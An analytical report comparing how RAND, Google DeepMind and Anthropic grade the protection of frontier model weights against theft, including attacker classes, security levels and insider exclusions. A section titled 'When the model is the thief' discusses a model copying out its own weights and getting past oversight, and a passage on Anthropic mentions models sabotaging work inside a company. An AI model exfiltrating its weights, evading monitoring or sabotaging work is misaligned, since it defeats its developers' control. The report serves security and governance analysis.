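# How frontier AI developers' security frameworks describe the protection of model weights

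## What model weights are and how RAND grades their protection

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large language model consists of a very large file of these numbers and a much smaller description of how to combine them, called its architecture. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own computers without the company that trained it. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models therefore guard the weights closely against exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of weights out of the developer's control.

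Developers such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. These frameworks describe the protection of model weights in very different ways. One developer cites a numbered security level, another names the attackers it intends to stop, and others describe who has access or which audits they have passed. It is hard to tell from the wording alone which developer promises more. The closest thing to a common scale comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and defines five matching levels of security.

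### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, but the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from the structure of the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the 2024 scheme to training know-how, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability".

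Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the developer's safeguards. A company that sells access to a model receives every request on its own servers, so it can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can't do any of this when a thief runs a stolen copy elsewhere. The copy will still have been trained to refuse certain requests, but the thief can remove those refusals with further training. The developer also can't recall or patch the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

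Stealing a model's weights is different from misusing the model through the product. A customer who talks a chatbot into helping with a cyberattack has not taken the weights, and the developer can quickly cut the customer off and improve its filters. RAND excludes this kind of misuse from its scope, along with sabotage of the model. However, an attacker can also ask the product huge numbers of questions and use the answers to reconstruct the weights or train an imitation. RAND counts both techniques as attacks on the weights, although its experts gave even the strongest attackers only middling odds of success with them.

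In an open release, the developer publishes the weights on purpose, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Like a successful theft, an open release lets outsiders run the model without supervision. It requires different security planning, however, because guarding any particular copy has no value once the weights are public. In RAND's view, a developer should decide whether to publish by asking whether the model's risks justify controlling access at all. The grading scheme applies only if the answer is yes.

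Weights are also comparatively easy to protect. They run to terabytes, so moving them takes time and leaves traces, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most people who work with a model need only its outputs, so the developer can give them access through an interface that makes the weights difficult to copy.

### Five classes of attacker

For the 2024 report, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts, among them government security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats, and checked what they heard against published cases. (An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it or whom someone pressures into misusing it.) The result was a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND groups them into nine categories:

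- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorized physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The breadth of the list matters because an attacker usually needs only one weak spot. Excellent software security does not stop a bribed administrator, and RAND stresses that extra spending in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

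Attackers differ in which of these methods they can use. RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC), which it defines by the people, time and money behind a single operation and what the attackers already have when they begin. The figures below come from Nevo and colleagues' definitions.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; hackers who attack at random | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
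| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
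| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

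The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in the lower classes can. OC3 is unusual because it groups a team of ten hackers with a single resentful researcher. Nevo and colleagues explain that defending against the two takes a comparable investment, even though the defenses only partly overlap.

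Each class describes an operation, so the same organization can appear in more than one class. A strong hacker group that attacks targets at random counts as OC2. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run only a handful at OC5. So when a developer writes that it defends against "state actors", the level of threat still depends on how much the state wants the weights.

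### Reading a security level

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the class of attacker it should stop. SL1 should probably stop amateurs, and SL2 most opportunistic professionals. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 adds most standard operations by leading state-level institutions. RAND makes a much weaker claim for SL5, defining it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

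RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack vector would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic security. For the best-placed OC3 attackers, Nevo and colleagues report a 4 for finding and using a previously unknown software flaw, for bribery, and for compromising services or equipment that the company buys. A developer that says its weights are at SL3 is claiming that its own defenses would probably defeat an OC3 attacker, such as a criminal syndicate with ten experienced people, several months and a million dollars, whichever of these routes it chose. The claim also covers a resentful researcher who already has a login. It is not a guarantee, and it applies to one operation at a time, so the odds that at least one attack succeeds are higher if twenty syndicates try.

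The developer's SL3 claim does not cover an operation in which a foreign intelligence service assigns a hundred people to the same target for a year. The developer's defenses would still hinder such an operation and might stop it, but the SL3 claim is no reason to expect that they would.

The gap follows from how RAND built the levels. RAND generally introduces a defense against an attack at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that attack. Placing an agent in the company as a job candidate and evading physical access controls each scored 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so defenses aimed specifically at such attacks start at SL4. RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for states (the report's summary gives the number as about a dozen). A company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered these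 vectors.

RAND's security levels have two further limits. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a developer that claims SL2 is not claiming protection against its own staff. RAND's analysis of state attackers also mostly assumes a foreign intelligence service working in secret. Protecting weights is much harder than the level suggests if the developer's own government is willing to run operations against it within the country.

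### The goal and the benchmark

"SL3" can refer either to a goal, which states which attackers the system should be likely to stop, or to the RAND benchmark, a list of concrete measures that RAND and its experts estimate to be the minimum for reaching that goal. The benchmarks are cumulative, and even a small selection from RAND's lists gives an idea of how steeply the demands rise.

| Level | Goal: probably stops | Some measures from the benchmark |
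|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication; an access log; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional efforts | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; logging of all sensitive interactions; mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder; an insider threat program; two independent security layers |
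| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects the weights while they are in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (a plausible claim only) | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to that for top-secret US intelligence; eight independent layers |

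A developer might carry out every measure on the SL3 list and still miss the goal because a thief could take a forgotten, less protected copy of the weights from another system. Another developer might reach the goal with measures that RAND never listed. RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. It suggests that a developer who falls short of a benchmark in every area probably falls short of the goal as well.

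The 2024 benchmarks are far from a compliance regime. A separate RAND study of high-risk sectors such as nuclear, chemicals and health care identifies four elements of working regimes: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. The benchmarks offer a draft of the requirements, but a developer that cites them does not become subject to verification or enforcement by doing so.

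RAND's experts also agreed more on the lists for the lower security levels than on those for the higher ones. They largely converged on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They were also split on how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others found such a sharp cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that tighter interfaces could ease much of this disagreement, since a researcher who can use the weights but cannot copy them is less of a risk.

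A security level's benchmark can also stop meeting its goal over time. The feasibility scores describe 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay, Nevo expects AI models themselves to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If ten people with good AI tools can do what once took thirty, the goal of SL3 stays the same, but the measures that met it in 2024 may no longer be enough. Only a developer that promises the goal, rather than the 2024 list of measures, has committed to keeping up with such changes.

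A safety framework that cites only "SL3" therefore doesn't make clear whether the developer means the goal or the benchmark. The goal is an outcome that is difficult to prove, while the benchmark is a set of measures that are easier to inspect but may not achieve that outcome.

### How far away SL5 is

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", mainly because a commercial model has to be online. The SL5 benchmark keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection except where customers are using the model. RAND did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. It called for new hardware that would hold the weights and return answers without ever exposing the file, much as banks use sealed devices to handle cryptographic keys. RAND estimated that developing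 and deploying the missing measures might take around five years, and it was unclear whether companies would start without outside pressure.

RAND added that achieving all of SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, the report's lead author, gives two kinds of reason in the 2025 essay. The first is about incentives. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign power compromises its model, and it will lose ground to its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. This is a fair argument for public intervention, but it would apply to SL3 as much as to SL5.

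The second kind of reason is specific to the top of the scale and seems the stronger one. Governments have resources that companies cannot buy. Nevo mentions anti-tamper technology that US agencies have so far withheld, intelligence about foreign operations that company staff need clearances to see, and test attacks by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA that use methods no commercial tester can imitate. Screening employees as strictly as SL5 would demand might require changes to employment law. Nevo also proposes a two-to-three-year national program that would include full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo is campaigning for that program, which is a reason for some skepticism about the urgency, but the essay's assessment of the starting point agrees with the 2024 report that the United States was "still years away" from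 being able to protect these systems against hostile states.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out an architecture for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run finished models. The tradeoff is limited connectivity and fixed software. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has also appeared. Both documents are plans, not evidence that a developer has reached SL5.

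### Four ways to describe security

Numbered levels are only one way for a developer to describe its security, and safety frameworks use four.

A graded scale is an ordered set of named security levels, each meant to provide more protection than the last. RAND's is the best known, but a developer can also write its own. With a scale, a developer can easily say that a more dangerous model will get more protection. It sets a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and ties it to a level on the scale. The protection then depends on how that security level is defined, and "Level 3" on a developer's own scale need not resemble RAND's SL3.

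A threat-actor goal states which attackers a developer's security should stop, without using a numbered level. An example would be "We aim to stop organized criminals and malicious employees, but not a determined state." Such a goal may be equivalent to that of a RAND level, which can be checked by comparing the attackers it names with RAND's classes OC1 to OC5. Threat-actor goals are usually less precise, though, since "sophisticated attackers" might mean ten people or a thousand.

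An access-control commitment is a promise about who may reach the weights and how. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta once promised to limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it, during the same period that it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Such a promise is concrete and directly addresses the risk from insiders, but it doesn't specify which attackers the restriction would stop or how many people have jobs that require access.

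The remaining way to describe protection is to list controls or certificates. Controls are individual measures, such as encryption or hardware login keys. A certificate is an outside auditor's confirmation that the company follows a published security standard. RAND's benchmarks are also lists of this kind, and they include existing standards. SL3 includes the measures in a US government standard for protecting sensitive information (NIST SP 800-171), and SL4 includes the government's strictest requirements for its cloud suppliers (FedRAMP High). Each standard is only one of dozens of entries at its level, so a developer that holds a respectable certificate may have shown real discipline and still be far from meeting the RAND level that lists the standard.

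One framework can mix all four. A developer might require SL3 for models above a certain capability threshold, promise that only a small team can access the weights in the meantime, and cite an audit certificate as evidence of good practice. Of these, only the reference to SL3 indicates which attackers the developer expects to stop.

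## Google DeepMind: RAND levels attached to capability thresholds

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, makes the most direct use of RAND's levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To define one, DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. DeepMind then recommends a security level for the weights of any model with those abilities. The latest version is *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, dated April 17, 2026. DeepMind's frontier safety web page listed nothing newer in late July.

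DeepMind uses tests called early warning evaluations to check how close a model is to a CCL. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, so that a strong result prompts a closer look before the model reaches the CCL. If DeepMind concludes that a model has reached a CCL, it has to decide whether the risk of continuing is acceptable. The security of the weights is one of the conditions, and it applies to further development as well as release, which makes sense because weights can be stolen before a model is released.

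### How DeepMind's grading changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set out its own scale of security levels, from 0, meaning standard industry controls such as multifactor authentication, to 4, at which people generally cannot access the weights at all. DeepMind equated its level 1 roughly with RAND's level 3, and its level 4 roughly with RAND's level 5. It had not yet decided which security level each critical capability level (CCL) would require.

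Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced this scale with a RAND level for each misuse CCL. It recommended SL2 for models that help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published that September, kept those levels and added a CCL for harmful manipulation at SL2. Version 3.1 then raised the levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation from 2 to "2+".

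The RAND levels have been fairly stable, but DeepMind has made some of the text around them less specific. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of reaching the research-acceleration threshold. Since version 3.0, the framework has given no figure and has referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This makes it less clear when the attached security level applies, because that depends on DeepMind deciding that a model has reached the threshold.

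DeepMind has also changed what it says about stopping work. In version 1.0, it wrote that it would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols, if a model reached the warning stage before the right protections were ready. In version 2.0, it wrote that the response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such sentence and instead list the conditions under which DeepMind will accept the risk of continuing. DeepMind could still pause if a model failed to meet these conditions.

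### The levels in version 3.1

Version 3.1 has five critical capability levels (CCLs). Three concern people misusing the model, including for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, and two concern the model's ability to do machine-learning research and development (ML R&D).

| CCL | What the model can do | Recommended level | DeepMind's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | 2+ | Defenses against some CBRN threats are hard to build, so a theft or leak could be highly damaging. But the actors who would gain most are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the OC3 level. |
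| Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model. But automated cyber defense and social adaptation could limit the damage, so the costs of higher security to innovation are probably not warranted. |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at a severe scale | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society can defend itself, which counts against costly security. |
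| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. But the speedup will probably come from whole systems of models and workflows, which makes the weights alone less valuable. |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far more powerful capabilities, perhaps catastrophically. This justifies exceptional security despite the costs, but the whole field must adopt it. |

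In each case, DeepMind weighs the damage from a theft against the drawbacks of strict security, such as slower work when researchers can no longer copy a model to whichever machine they like. In the cyber entry, DeepMind concedes that well-resourced states might want the model, yet it designed the additions in level 2+ to guard against insiders and attackers outside government. It accepts some risk of theft by a state because it expects defenders to adapt. That expectation may be right, but DeepMind does not estimate how quickly they would adapt.

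DeepMind doesn't call for SL5 at any CCL. This is surprising for a model that can automate AI research, because DeepMind's account of the danger suggests that the most capable states would make stealing it a top priority, and only SL5 covers top-priority operations by such states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, which would be a reasonable ground for stopping at SL4, although DeepMind doesn't cite that judgment.

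### What level 2+ adds

RAND has no level 2+. Google DeepMind defines it as SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". For comparison, its examples for plain level 2 in version 3.0 were ordinary forms of good security, such as authentication, physical controls, secure storage of the model and a response to suspicious activity. For 2+, it lists further measures that a developer might take:

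- a dedicated team for insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- processing untrusted inputs only in isolated environments
- test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries
- an active search for intruders, with incident response around the clock

These additions address a gap in RAND's SL2, which does not cover insiders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes them for this reason. The two groups of attackers resemble those in the Security Goal of the EU Code of Practice.

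RAND's SL3 covers the same two groups, but it is not equivalent to 2+. SL3 means that the defenses would probably defeat these attackers, while DeepMind says only that the 2+ measures are "designed to address" the risk from them, without saying how likely the measures are to work.

The example measures also differ. Only the level 3 examples include stronger infrastructure, measures to prevent data from leaving, and controls that stop one person from accessing the weights alone. Level 2+ seems to rely more on vetting employees and detecting theft as it happens, so a determined employee who passed the background check might still be able to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Some of the 2+ measures may not be new at Google, since DeepMind elsewhere in version 3.1 describes background checks as one of its "baseline controls" against employees who misuse models.

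DeepMind's argument for stopping at RAND level 2+ for CBRN is that the people who would gain most from a stolen model are probably the least able to steal it. A small group with modest funds might need an AI model's help to make a weapon, but it probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated theft. A state could, but it already has its own scientists and would gain less.

This argument is weak because the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights to extort Google or sell copies, and one of those copies could reach a group that wants a biological weapon. DeepMind mentions the danger of a leak in the same table entry, but when it explains why it does not recommend stronger security, it considers only whether the eventual users could carry out the theft. It made almost the same argument word for word in version 3.0, when it recommended level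 2 without the "+". The "+" improves on this reasoning because it also covers well-resourced criminals, but it does not cover a state that steals the weights and then loses control of them.

### When the model is the thief

DeepMind also applies RAND's levels to the threat of a model copying its own weights out of the company. In the section on ML R&D, it writes that security measures also protect against this. DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote that RAND's scheme does not specifically address this case, but says it uses the scheme for now as the most useful reference available.

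RAND's levels are a poor fit for a model acting as the attacker because RAND grades attackers by people, money, time and starting position. A model has no staff or budget in the usual sense, and it starts on servers that hold its weights. If engineers use it to write and run code, it may also have working credentials. The closest match is the OC3 insider, but RAND assumes that an insider has far fewer resources than a professional team. That assumption might not hold for a model that runs as hundreds of copies at once.

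Some of RAND's measures would work against both human attackers and a model trying to copy out its own weights. For example, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a building slows down both. Other measures, such as background checks and protection against bribery, are irrelevant to stopping a model. Two companies could therefore both be at SL3 against human attackers but differ greatly in how well they could contain their own models.

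DeepMind also ties its higher security levels, 3 and 4, to a model's skill at AI research. The ability that matters most here, getting past oversight, falls under a separate threshold for stealth and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about its setting). DeepMind attaches no security level to that threshold. It promises instead to assess the risk periodically and to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if the risk from internal use is too high. Those safeguards might work better against a scheming model than a higher RAND level would, but readers cannot use the RAND scale to judge how hard it would be for the model to get its weights out.

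### How firm the levels are

"Security level 3" in Google DeepMind's framework means protection "generally aligned" with RAND's SL3. DeepMind says it is adopting RAND's goals and principles, not its benchmarks, and expects the concrete measures at each level to change substantially. There is a good case for this, since a commitment to a goal still applies when attackers improve. However, DeepMind has not committed to any particular measure, and it presents even its own examples as things a level "may include".

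DeepMind also presents each level as its view of the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and says the recommendations will be of limited social use unless the entire field follows them. GovAI's reviewer writes that DeepMind "commits to a higher security standard" in version 3.1, but "recommends" would be closer to the text. DeepMind says its own security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

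Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) argues that security is a collective-action problem, because one company's spending on it achieves much less if thieves can get an equally capable model from a less careful rival. DeepMind calls for common industry standards and wants security to be proportionate to the risk, so that it leaves room for access and innovation.

This argument is strongest when several developers have similar models, and much weaker when one is ahead, because a thief then has no substitute to steal. The first company to fully automate AI research would be ahead in this way, at least for a while, yet this is the threshold where DeepMind most emphasizes that the whole field must act together. If Google gets there first, SL4 protection at Google alone would still be very valuable.

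The most important qualification is that DeepMind can accept a model's security after the model reaches a CCL without applying the recommended level. Under its conditions for accepting risk, it can also "otherwise assess" that the existing security is adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

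DeepMind's reason is again that extra protection achieves little if a thief can get the same capability elsewhere. This works badly as a rule for a whole industry, because if every developer may settle for the protection its rivals provide, none has to move first, and the recommended level may never take effect anywhere. The comparison is also hard to make, because developers seldom publish how well they protect their weights. DeepMind doesn't explain how it would find out or which rivals it would count.

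Version 3.1 is slightly stricter than version 3.0 in one respect. Version 3.0 listed the three options after the words "if, for example", which left room for other reasons to accept the risk. Version 3.1 uses only "if". This probably changes little in practice, because the "otherwise assess" option is so broad.

The numbered levels also do not apply to the lower thresholds that DeepMind introduced in version 3.1, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). The two TCLs, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness, cover harm that is significant but not severe. According to an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), their purpose is to spot less extreme risks sooner. DeepMind promises only that security at these thresholds will be adequate in its own judgment, or that the benefits of an open release will outweigh the risks.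 A lighter response to a smaller risk is reasonable, but the CBRN threshold differs from the corresponding CCL only in using "significant" instead of "severe", and GovAI's reviewer points out that DeepMind does not explain the difference in practice. DeepMind's interpretation of these words may therefore determine whether a model's weights call for level 2+ or for no stated level.

DeepMind makes all of these judgments internally. It argues that some subjectivity is unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is still young. GovAI's reviewer accepts that the framework has improved but objects that it offers little outside accountability. The framework does not identify who makes which decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. When a model reaches a CCL, DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low,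 to support its review of deployment safeguards such as filters and monitoring. For the security of the weights, it promises penetration tests and other assessments but no equivalent written argument.

### A model that reaches two thresholds

Suppose DeepMind trains a model that gives substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks and also makes DeepMind's own AI research much faster. The model has reached the cyber CCL, for which DeepMind recommends level 2+, and the research-acceleration CCL, for which it recommends level 3. DeepMind gives no rule for a model that reaches both. But it calls each level a minimum, and there is only one set of weights to protect, so the natural reading is that level 3 applies.

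DeepMind would then probably keep the 2+ measures, such as the insider-risk team, and add controls so that no one could access the weights alone. Even if those defenses met RAND's goal for SL3, a foreign intelligence service might still be able to steal the weights. DeepMind tolerates the risk from states in the cyber case because defenders can adapt to AI-assisted attacks. That reasoning doesn't cover a stolen model that also speeds up the thief's AI research.

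DeepMind might also apply level 3 protection late. In version 2.0, the acceleration threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development. Since version 3.0, it has applied only to a model that "has been used" in this way. DeepMind's researchers must therefore work with the model long enough to see the effect before it meets the threshold, and the weights might have only level 2+ protection during that time. DeepMind can act sooner if the model crosses an alert threshold, and it says that it applies protections early "where appropriate", but it does not promise level 3 before the model reaches the CCL.

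If a rival has a similar model and DeepMind believes the rival protects it at about SL2, DeepMind could conclude that its own 2+ protection exceeds the rival's and is therefore adequate. It could then continue developing the model without ever reaching level 3 and still follow its framework.

### What the model reports reveal

Google DeepMind publishes reports on how it applied the framework to particular models. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives no security level for that model's weights, which is consistent with version 3.0 of the framework because DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached any critical capability level (CCL). The model came closest in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of tests, which put it above the alert threshold, but it completed none of 13 newer, more realistic challenges from start to finish.

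The report describes weight security in a single paragraph. DeepMind writes that it protects the model with measures including access management, physical security, endpoint security (protection for laptops and other devices), infrastructure hardening and threat detection. It says it has a "multi-tiered system" for matching security to risk but doesn't identify the tier it used. Several of these measures also appear among DeepMind's examples for level 2 in version 3.0, but this is weak evidence about the level attained because such broad categories could fit almost any level on RAND's scale. For example, "access management" could mean a basic access log, which RAND lists at SL1, or supervised access for everyone, which it lists at SL5.

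The question is more pressing for Gemini 4 Argon, whose *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* Google released in October 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the summary of the safety assessment in the model's shorter model card "cannot rule out various thresholds". In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind explained that it applies protections accordingly when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL. A recommended security level therefore comes with any of Argon's thresholds that are CCLs, but not with any that are only TCLs.

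The 217-page Argon report has a chapter on mitigations with headings for training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of the AI and trusted access, but no heading for the protection of weights. A security level could still appear under one of those headings or in the assessment of a particular threshold. For any CCL that Google could not rule out, readers would need to know whether Google applied the recommended security level or judged another level adequate.

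## Anthropic: from its own safety levels to arguments about attackers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began with its own graded scale and has since largely moved away from it. It first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In versions 1 and 2, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic keeps the existing levels for current models. For more dangerous models, it asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that particular kinds of attackers won't cause a catastrophe.

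### The ASL-2 and ASL-3 security standards

Each ASL has a deployment standard, which covers misuse through the product, and a security standard, which mainly covers theft of the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes ASL-2 security as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which is close to RAND's goal for SL2. At ASL-3, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Because "most attackers" is vague, Anthropic also lists the attackers it has in mind. It gives no RAND equivalents, so the last column below matches its descriptions to RAND's definitions.

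| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? | Closest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | Yes | Up to OC3 |
| State-sponsored programs using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | Often OC2 |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Yes | Weaker than RAND's OC3 insiders |
| Employees who have or can request such access | No, since version 2.2 | OC3 insiders |
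| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws | No | Probably OC4 |
| State-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 and OC5 |

Despite the matching number, ASL-3 falls somewhere between RAND's SL2 and SL3. It covers roughly the same outside attackers as SL3, but SL3 also covers a resentful researcher who has access to the company's systems.

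Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Like Google DeepMind's reasoning about weapons, this reasoning overlooks anyone else who might end up with a copy of the model.

ASL-3 security applied at two capability thresholds: the ability to help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons, and the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. It had not yet written the details of ASL-4 but promised to do so before training or deploying such a model.

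Anthropic also committed to specific steps if it needed ASL-3 security and could not provide it. It would use an equally protective stopgap, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network built only for that purpose. If that failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any comparable or stronger model until the security was ready. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to go that far, but these commitments were still much firmer than Google DeepMind's.

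### The insider exclusion

Version 2.1 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the scope of ASL-3. In version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Its page of policy updates calls the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

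The footnote matters more than this suggests because Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. That includes a junior engineer who can request an hour's access, but not an expert hacker on the sales team who has no such access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to take the weights.

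In the changelog reproduced in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold. For weapons, Anthropic worried that many people might get an unguarded model. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It added that only a few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they did not change the risk much.

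Although a jailbreak is probably more likely than theft by an insider, Anthropic can patch a jailbreak once it finds one, and it can't take back a stolen file. An employee who published the weights would also give the model, without its safeguards, to the large number of people Anthropic was worried about. The small number of employees with access also makes insider theft easier to guard against, since a few dozen people are easier to supervise closely than a few thousand.

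Anthropic argued that the main danger from models that automate junior research work was sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. This argument leaves out the model's value to a thief, which is Google DeepMind's reason for recommending RAND level 3 for models that accelerate AI research.

Anthropic gave a different explanation nine months later. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both explanations may be true, but someone who read only the 2025 changelog would conclude that Anthropic didn't need this protection and wouldn't learn that the company lacked it.

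### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put the ASL-3 standard into practice. Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out. It reported more than 100 new security controls.

The most unusual measure is a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Customers mostly receive text, which takes up little space, while the weights fill terabytes, so a low limit slows down a thief far more than it slows the product. A two-terabyte file takes less than six hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second, but more than three weeks at 1 megabyte per second. The delay gives the security team time to notice and block unusual traffic, even if the attacker has already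 broken into the system.

In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It expected that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would become very difficult "over time". It also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step toward that.

Employees who need access to the weights must go through two-party authorization. They have to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account usually can't reach the weights with that account alone.

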